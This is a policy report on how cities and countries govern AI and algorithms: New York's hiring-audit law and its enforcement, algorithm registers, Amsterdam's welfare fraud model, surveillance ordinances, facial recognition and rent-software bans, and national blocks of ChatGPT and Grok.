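Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers obeyed the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers asking for corrections.

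The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in their searches, and often mistook diversity statements or financial audits for what they were looking for. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings apply more to professional jobs than to shop or warehouse jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

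The study can't establish that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software at all, or might give it too little weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit where no student would find it, or paid for one and kept the result quiet. Only some of these are violations, and outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so nobody can work out what share of them comply.

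Whether the law covers a tool depends on how recruiters use it. Two employers can rent the same software from the same vendor and only one may need an audit, so a candidate who applies to both may be protected at only one. When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

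Employers also have a good reason to keep a bad result to themselves. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, and a federal case could cost much more than the city's fine. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The auditors may have been too gloomy, but it seems likelier that employers were mostly publishing the good results. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Some of this legal risk has eased because President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such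 cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had reports in the collection, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. Tracking software doesn't always rank people, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

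In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the Cornell study's nine low ratios than it looks, because a report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts an audit in the 53%. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, particularly for small groups. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, either alone or in combination with sex.

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left some people out for this reason. Several left out more people than they counted. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If the example in the table had 50 more applicants who didn't state their sex, the audit would leave them out and still publish a ratio of 0.67 for women. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it would have selected 30 women out of 200, or 15%, and the ratio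 would fall to 0.5. If it selected all 50 instead, it would have selected 80 out of 200, or 40%, and the women's rate would be a third higher than the men's.

The researchers applied this method to the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty about a number meant to help applicants judge whether a tool is fair.

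The law also allows an employer to use an audit that pools data from several companies using the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included some of the same results. Pooling makes statistical sense for a small employer, but the audit on a company's website may then contain little or no data about that company's own hiring. An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data instead, and in some audits the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will show almost no gap between groups, however the tool scores real applicants.

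Employers didn't always repeat the audit, either. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the old address, which erased the previous one. The city keeps no central collection, so audits can be compared over time only where somebody saved a copy.

The law gave researchers a dataset, though a poor one, on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Before 2023 the public had almost no such figures. Employers that went through an audit also had to ask what their software did and whether they needed it. It is unknown whether any of this reduced discrimination in hiring, and the published audits can't show whether it did.

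### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the auditors called the system "ineffective".

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 17 have not been proved, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of interpretation. The Comptroller's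 staff also found that DCWP had not properly used its workbook for such investigations or its option to ask the city's technology office for help.

Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed all 32 companies as having posted audits. So the department missed most of the likely faults even among employers that were visibly trying to comply, and its review didn't cover employers that had posted nothing.

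The department otherwise waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring tools in the period. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Better call handling would have helped only a little, because the people with the strongest reason to complain usually can't know they have grounds. A candidate who gets a rejection email doesn't know whether software scored the application, how much weight the score had, or whether an audit is posted on the employer's site.

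Six months earlier, DCWP's commissioner had told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had taken an "education-first approach", with public hearings and meetings for employers, auditors and civil rights groups. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring because it had hardly looked for any.

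### Why did the law achieve so little?

The narrow definition is probably the main reason so few audits exist. The most direct evidence is the 23 employers who said the law didn't apply to them, though some may not have used hiring software at all. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules on behalf of civil society groups, so they weren't neutral, but the text of the rules supports their view that the definition is narrow. The law's phrase "substantially assist" would ordinarily include a score that counts for a third of the decision, but the rules exclude such a score if anything else counts for as much. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer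 and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on a draft, had warned that the department was defining the tools too narrowly.

Complaint-led enforcement explains why bad audits stayed online better than it explains why other audits were missing. The Comptroller's evidence on bad audits is strong because its auditors repeated DCWP's review and tested its phone line, rather than asking people for their opinions. The evidence on missing audits is weaker because nobody investigated the employers who had posted none. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it. They are probably right, because DCWP defended its approach by citing a lack of resources.

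Still, the law's definition of the software it covers would soon limit tougher enforcement. If an inspector interviewed a recruiter, watched a demonstration of the software and established that the score counted for exactly as much as the CV, the software would fall outside the definition and the employer would not be in breach.

Another explanation is that the law put the duty on employers, who mostly rent their software and, like their auditors, usually have no access to its code or training data. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from both employers and vendors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

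Employers' limited access to the software doesn't explain why so few audits appeared. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without looking inside the software, using a list of who applied, who got through, and their race and sex. The employer has much of that information or can ask the vendor for it. Vendors have an interest in helping because an audit makes their product easier to sell in New York, and some have posted audits themselves.

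An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.67 for women can't tell whether the software marks people down for career breaks, the wording of their CVs or something else, and it can't retrain the software. It can stop using the tool, change the pass mark or give the score less weight. If it gives the score less weight, the law may no longer require an audit. Candidates may benefit if the people who take over the decision are fairer than the software, but the public would learn nothing more about the tool.

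Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would count, however the employer claims to use it. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a public collection of all audits. A cheaper step would be to make every large employer file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed neither would then be in breach, and an inspector could prove that a statement was false.

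### What has changed since the audit

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, trained staff, checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where needed. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample and would gain from stricter enforcement. But DLA Piper also reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations.

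Those refusals came under the previous leadership. Mayor Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as commissioner, and has since given the department more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

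The law itself has not changed. In August 2026 the department's page on it still said that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023, and mentioned no newer rule. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published in 2025, and the department does not appear to have announced a fine under the law since. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but adds no duty for private employers. The city has tried or considered several other measures on algorithms, including a council bill, reported in May, that would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

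More staff and a commissioner who wants to bring cases should improve the quality of the published audits fairly quickly, because the Comptroller has already shown where the faults are. They will do much less about employers who say they are exempt. The three tests those employers rely on come from the department's rules, while the law itself says only "substantially assist or replace". Commissioner Levine could therefore propose a broader definition without a new law from the council, although employers would probably challenge it in court.

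## What have algorithm registers, surveillance ordinances and local bans achieved?

New York City's hiring law was hard to enforce partly because nobody had a list of the employers using the software it covered. A city should find it easier to learn what its own agencies use, since it employs the people who run the systems. Some cities have published registers of their algorithms. Others have required a council vote before an agency can acquire surveillance technology, or have banned particular uses of a technology. A few have banned private landlords from using software that sets rents.

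### New York's search for a list

In 2018 New York City set up a task force of officials and outside experts to examine automated decision systems, such as the software that matches pupils to schools. An early draft of the law that created it would have made agencies publish their source code, but the council settled for a study. Members asked for a list of the systems in use, and the city did not give them one. Some members complained about this at a council hearing in April 2019. The task force's report, published that November, made general recommendations and included no list.

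Local Law 35 of 2022 replaced the study with a requirement that each agency report every year on the algorithmic tools it has used, including what each tool is for, what data it uses and whether a vendor was involved. Agencies must report only tools that materially affect the public, and each agency judges which of its tools do.

Requiring agencies to list their AI tools does not ensure that they check them. In February 2023 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's AI governance and found that the city had no effective framework for it. Agencies had to report some tools but had no rules on using them. The police, for example, had not decided how accurate their facial recognition software needed to be.

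### What the registers contain

Public transparency is a common aim of local AI policies, according to a review of 21 US cities and counties covered in the Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers in September 2020. The early entries were few and mostly harmless, such as Helsinki's chatbots for parking and health centres. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen objected that registers take for granted that a city should use the algorithms, and can leave out the most contentious ones.

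Amsterdam's algorithm register invited residents to give feedback (City of Amsterdam, 2021). NL Digital Government reports that the city merged it into the national register on 1 January 2025, which reduced its management costs. A full entry in the national register gives the system's purpose, the data it uses, the role of staff in the decision, the risk assessments and whether the system is still in use.

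In a 2023 student thesis, Janssen found that 54% of the values in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register were empty and that a third of entries were too difficult for the average citizen to read. The register has grown a good deal since, so the share of empty values may have fallen. *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), a statement from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted 1,000 algorithms in July 2025, but more than half of the country's municipalities had registered none. The register has since reached 1,432 entries. The authority wants to make registration compulsory for government bodies.

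It's unclear whether anyone uses algorithm registers. In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found that public bodies disclose selectively and that watchdog groups and regulators did not find the registers useful. She also found signs that writing an entry may make officials more careful with their algorithms. That benefit would not require the public to read the register, but agencies that filed no entries would miss it.

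San José creates register entries from the reviews it already does when buying AI. This should make the register more reliable for new purchases than one that depends on departments remembering to file. It will still miss free tools and features that a vendor adds later. There is much less independent research on San José's and Helsinki's registers than on the Dutch one.

City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* is the Dutch register entry for Smart Check, software that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The entry claims that the model can judge which applications deserve investigation "better than a staff member", and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Both claims failed when the city tested them on real applicants in 2023. The entry lists the system as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but it still makes both claims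 and was edited in September 2025 without adding the test result.

### Amsterdam's fraud-detection pilot

The results are public because Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw filed a public records request. In response, the city released several versions of the model and data on how it had scored applicants. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) combines the city's own tests with the journalists' analysis of the same model.

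In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to flag welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's existing investigations found nothing wrong, and each one could delay money that the applicant needed. The city hoped the software would flag fewer people and catch more real errors. Staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

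The city defined fairness as different groups facing wrongful investigation at similar rates. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The journalists reproduced these results. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

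Because the city owned the model, its data scientists could change how it was trained. They gave less weight to past cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error, and more weight to those in which someone with a Western nationality had. After that, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and internal tests showed a 20% gain in accuracy. A New York employer that finds a low impact ratio in rented hiring software can't change the model in this way.

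From April to July 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers also reviewed. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was ending the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultants Deloitte.

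Officials had wanted another year of testing, and the pilot's small size supported their case. An advisory council that includes welfare recipients had put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, which would be about 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot, so a few cases either way could change the comparison between the model and the caseworkers. But the council had opposed the project since 2022, partly because it thought scoring everyone to catch 3% was disproportionate, and more testing would not have answered that objection.

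Dropping the model was reasonable because it hadn't done the job that justified the risk. The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

Smart Check shows how much a government can learn when it controls the system. Amsterdam could choose the training data, test for bias, correct what it found and compare the software with its own staff. It needed to do all of this to discover that a model that passed its laboratory tests failed on live applications. A city that rents its software can still compare it with its own staff if the contract allows, and that comparison produced Amsterdam's most important result.

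### Approval before purchase

Under a surveillance ordinance, an agency must get the council's permission before it acquires or uses a surveillance tool. Seattle passed one of the first in 2013, but it covered only equipment. In 2016 the police bought Geofeedia, software for monitoring social media, and nobody reviewed it because it wasn't hardware. Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017) replaced the earlier law with one that also covered software and applied to tools the city already had.

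Government Technology's *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight* describes the first two years of the city's oversight process. City staff reviewed hundreds of technologies and decided that 29, mostly police tools, needed approval. For each, the department writes an impact report and holds public meetings, which takes six or seven months. A working group drawn mostly from communities that police have historically watched then comments, and the council votes. Council members postponed the vote on the first two reports partly because each was about 150 pages long.

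In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied the surveillance ordinances of Seattle and five other cities. They found notable cases in which city staff did not recognise that a technology on the list relied on algorithms or machine learning. A tool could therefore pass review without anyone examining its errors. Seattle's police licence plate readers, for example, scanned about 37,000 plates a day. If the software misread 1% of them, it would produce about 370 wrong plates a day, and a report that treated the device as a camera would not mention these errors. Seattle's ordinance also covers only surveillance, so a system like Smart Check, which scores information that people submit themselves, would probably fall outside it.

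In September 2024 Seattle removed 16 technologies from its list, leaving 12, after reapplying its criteria and dropping tools it no longer used, according to the City of Seattle. Some tools on the list have changed little. In 2019 the working group asked the police to keep licence plate data for 45 days instead of 90. In 2026 the police could still keep data on flagged plates for 90 days, until a new state law cut the period to 21.

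Seattle's largest recent decision followed the ordinance's process but went against the advice of the working group, which in July 2024 urged the city not to install police surveillance cameras. The cameras went live in May 2025, and officers can watch them in real time from a central facility. Less than four months later the council voted 7 to 2 to add more, as The Urbanist reports.

New York University's Policing Project audited the centre at the mayor's request and published its findings in November 2026. Barnett's *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* describes 19 recommendations. The police were supposed to use the centre for "serious and violent" crimes, but in practice they included misdemeanours of all kinds. They had promised to delete most footage after five days, but no written policy required this. The software also searches footage for objects and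 clothing, and a test search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon. The day after the findings were published, Mayor Katie Wilson announced an expansion, according to PubliCola. The auditors found these gaps by examining how officers used the centre, while the ordinance's impact report describes what a department intends.

### San Diego's backlog, and a sudden reversal

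San Diego has had the same kind of law since 2022. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by the immigrant rights group PANA, traces the law to a $30 million plan for streetlights that would measure traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, and after an outcry the city switched the cameras off in 2020.

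San Diego's surveillance ordinance requires a department to write a use policy, hold community meetings and write an impact report. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to review the tool before the council votes, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). The law originally gave the city one year to put all its existing technology through this process. StateScoop reported that in July 2023 the city had fully reviewed none of the roughly 300 technologies on its list.

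San Diego's council extended the deadline to September 2026. In January 2024, at the mayor's urging, it also exempted police databases and some other equipment, according to KPBS (2024). In December 2025 it approved 54 police technologies in one evening, 52 of them unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The meeting lasted nearly six hours, an average of under seven minutes per technology, though two were far more contentious than the rest. In July 2026, 24 technologies still awaited review, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The board expected to start on them by September, when it was supposed to finish.

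In December 2025 the San Diego police signed a contract for Flock Nova, software that combines records from licence plate readers, emergency calls and other sources. The city did not tell the board, the council or the public because it had decided that software analysing data from approved tools was exempt, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Police say they aren't using Flock Nova. Combined records can reveal far more about a person than any single source, so an ordinance that reviews cameras but exempts the software that analyses their data leaves out much of the risk.

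San Diego's surveillance ordinance gives the council a way to stop a tool it has already approved, because departments must report every year on each technology and the council can then withdraw its permission. Flock's licence plate readers keep a searchable record of every car that passes them. In November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board found both Flock and the police in breach of the ordinance, and advised the city to stop using the readers until the police fixed problems with their annual report (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). The council voted 5 to 3 to keep them.

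On 12 November 2026 local media reported that San Diego police had allegedly used licence plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Council members who had supported the readers changed sides, and the mayor promised not to use his veto (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026)). Four days later the council voted 7 to 0 to stop using the readers. By noon the next day all officers except two administrators had lost access. The council also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras, because they shared a contract worth nearly $12 million with the readers (Balc, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (2026)).

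The vote depended on the press report and on fears about federal immigration raids. The board's finding a year earlier that the police were breaking the rules hadn't been enough to bring it about. But without the ordinance there would have been no permission to withdraw. San Diego shut off a surveillance network in a day, whereas Los Angeles could only ask Waymo to keep its cars out of certain areas.

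### Banning police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its agencies from using facial recognition. The law also bars them from using results that others obtain with it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's law. In Austin, which passed its ban in 2020, officers received results from at least 13 searches that a neighbouring police force ran for them.

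These figures come from records that reporters obtained, so the true numbers may be higher. They are still far smaller than the figure for New York, which had no ban. Amnesty International found that police there used facial recognition in at least 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. Even allowing for New York's size and for unrecorded searches, the bans have probably prevented most of the use that would otherwise have happened. But officers can still get around them by emailing a request for a search, and neither city appears to have detected such requests itself.

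New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and partly lifted the ban in July 2022, after violent crime rose. The new rules let police ask a state centre to search for suspects in serious crimes, with trained examiners checking the matches. They also required the police to report to the council. Politico used those reports to examine the first year and found that nine of the 15 searches produced no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and nearly all the searches were for Black suspects.

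The police were also getting facial recognition from a source that the rules didn't allow. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that for two years officers had received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city. The software compared passers-by with a watch list and messaged officers' phones when it found a match. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, but the department included none of these cases in its reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts that April, after learning that they might be illegal.

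The city had neither bought nor run the cameras, so purchasing checks did not cover them. The council had required reports, but the police wrote them. San Francisco and New Orleans might have found the breaches sooner if an inspector outside the police had compared a sample of arrest files with the reported searches each year, which would require no access to the software.

### Banning software that sets rents

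RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each flat. For years the software drew on private data from competing landlords, including the rents tenants had agreed to pay. In October 2022 an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica raised the concern that landlords were in effect fixing prices by using the same software. Tenants sued, and in August 2024 so did the US Justice Department.

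In 2024 San Francisco passed the first local ban on selling or using software that advises landlords on rents or vacancies by analysing competitors' non-public data. Philadelphia, Minneapolis, Jersey City and others followed. Unlike the facial recognition bans, these laws bind private companies. The cities relied on their ordinary power to regulate local landlords and needed no authority over how RealPage built its software.

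RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025, shortly after the city passed its ban on rent-setting software, and Berkeley postponed enforcement. New York became the first state to ban such software that October, and RealPage sued there the next month. In both cases it argued that a recommended rent is speech protected by the First Amendment. The cities' best reply is that antitrust law has always forbidden competitors to coordinate prices, even though they do so through speech. No appeals court had ruled on the question by the end of 2025. A small city may back down long before an appeals court rules, because a lawsuit could cost it more than the ban is worth.

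In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. Any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Unlike a city ban, the settlement would apply nationwide, so it would also benefit tenants in cities that had passed no ban.

The savings for tenants are uncertain. In December 2024 the White House's economic advisers estimated that pricing software cost tenants in buildings that used it an average of $70 a month. That figure is a modelled estimate of the harm, and a ban might save tenants less, because landlords can still raise rents by watching one another's public listings. Breaches are also hard to detect, because tenants see the rent but not how it was set. To enforce a ban, a city could require large landlords to name the pricing software they use, and ask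 the vendors what data goes into it.

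## Do local conditions change the product, or does the company leave?

A company that dislikes a local condition can obey it, stop serving the place that imposed it, or sue, as RealPage did when Berkeley banned its rent-setting software. If it obeys, it can build a special version for that place or change the product for everyone. Changing it for everyone also protects people elsewhere whose governments did not ask for the change.

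### The company's three sums

A company can work out what each option would earn:

- Local version: its profit in the place, minus the cost of building and maintaining a separate version there.
- Global change: the same profit, minus the cost of changing the product everywhere, including any sales it loses because customers elsewhere like the new version less.
- Leaving: zero.

It should pick whichever is largest. The figures in this table are invented.

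| Situation | Profit at stake | Local version | Global change | Leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One city, cheap global change | $40m | 40 − 50 = −$10m | 40 − 30 = $10m | 0 | Change everywhere |
| One city, costly global change | $40m | 40 − 50 = −$10m | 40 − 60 = −$20m | 0 | Leave |
| Several cities, same rule | $90m | 90 − 50 = $40m | 90 − 60 = $30m | 0 | Local version |

Changing the product globally can be cheaper than making a local version, which needs its own testing, updates and support. One city's conditions can then improve the product worldwide. But if the global change costs $60 million, the company loses money whether it changes the product globally or makes a local version, so it leaves.

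When several cities adopt the same rule, the company has too much to lose by leaving. It builds a version for those cities only, so people elsewhere gain nothing. The cities have to demand the same version, as they do in pooled buying. If three cities, each worth $30 million to the company, demanded incompatible versions at $50 million apiece, the company would have to spend $150 million to earn $90 million, and it would leave all three.

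In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used a similar comparison to predict which parts of the EU's draft AI Act would spread abroad. They argue that the cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A company can add a notice for one country telling users they are talking to a chatbot at almost no cost, but a rule about training data might force it to train and maintain a second model.

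A company can obey most deployment conditions, such as street closures, in one city without changing anything elsewhere, so it stays. A condition that requires a change to the product's design is much harder to meet in only one place, so the company is more likely either to make the change elsewhere too or to leave.

### When one market's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the spread of European rules its usual name in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, she lists five conditions for a government to have this effect:

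- It has a large consumer market that companies can't afford to abandon.
- It has the expertise and institutions to write rules and enforce them.
- It has the political will to make the rules strict.
- It regulates something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to split their product or conduct between markets.

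A city or small country mainly lacks a large market. Few global companies can ignore the EU's roughly 450 million people. Many cities also lack expertise, as New York's consumer department admitted when it had to enforce the hiring law. Cities have plenty of political will, as the votes in Minneapolis showed. Their residents can't easily move to escape a rule, but they can use software through a connection that hides their location.

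Whether a company can offer different versions of its product in different places depends more on the product than on the government. Waymo runs much the same software everywhere, which helps explain why California's freeway order led it to pause freeway rides nationwide. Bradford also describes companies that could do so but keep one standard to protect their reputation.

No higher government can cancel the EU's rules, but Bradford's list of conditions doesn't include this protection. A city could meet all five of her conditions and still lose its rule to a state legislature.

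A large market doesn't guarantee influence, either. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study that found 58% of popular websites offered Americans two of the main rights in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* reports growing evidence that technology companies will withhold new services from Europe or offer worse versions there. Companies would probably be at least as willing to refuse to serve a city.

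### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

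The authority then published its terms for ChatGPT's return in a press release, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023). By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and let people object to training on their data. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements it made about them corrected or erased. Users in Italy had to declare their age, and a stronger age check was due by September.

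ChatGPT came back in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI asked only Italian users to confirm their age, but it let users across Europe fill in a form to keep their conversations out of training, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. It also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe, as ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports. A company can therefore decide for each feature whether to make a change locally or globally.

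These changes affected the product around the model. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, so it offered to delete them instead. The training form could affect later models by keeping some conversations out of their training data, but OpenAI did not build a new model to meet Italy's terms before restoring access.

OpenAI probably moved quickly because it risked losing more than the Italian market. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany also began looking into ChatGPT that spring, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force in April. A small country outside a bloc, making the same demands alone, might have waited much longer for a response.

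The block also disrupted work in Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a smaller immediate loss of 8.7%. Tools for getting around a block also reduce what a company loses by leaving, because they let some customers keep using its service.

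The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for its services across the EU. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it in February 2024. The court held that the unfinished Italian case should then have moved to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court found no legal basis for treating those violations separately.

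The block changed the product within a month, while the fine took 19 months and then collapsed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and that its chatbot remained banned in Italy in March 2026. That ban changed only the chatbot's availability, and anyone can still download DeepSeek's open models.

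European regulators have also affected how companies train models. After pressure from the Irish data protection authority, Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year and added safeguards before it resumed. In 2024, after the authority went to court, X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland has only about five million people, but its regulator was acting as lead authority for the whole EU market, and the companies had headquarters in Dublin, so another country of its size could not count on the same result.

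### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photos of real people into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block it (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

Malaysia's block on Grok began on 11 January and ended on the 23rd, two days after officials met representatives of X (Digital Policy Alert, *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*, 2026). The regulator said X had added safety measures but did not say what they were. Indonesia restored access around the start of February, after X described "layered" measures against misuse (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). The government promised to keep checking the measures and said it could block Grok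 again, Marketing-Interactive reports.

X had already announced two new limits on images in mid-January. One would stop all users worldwide from using Grok to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The other would block the generation of similar images only in places where they were illegal. But Britain's online safety regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations in the same week, so the two blocks can't fully explain the changes and may not be the main reason for them.

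The changes were probably filters around the model, since a company can add a filter in days and retraining takes longer. An official can test a filter by typing in forbidden requests, much as journalists tested New York's MyCity chatbot. Passing doesn't prove much, though, because users will keep trying new wordings. If Malaysia had published what X agreed to, other governments could have demanded the same measures, which would have cost X little to extend.

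### Uber and Lyft in Austin

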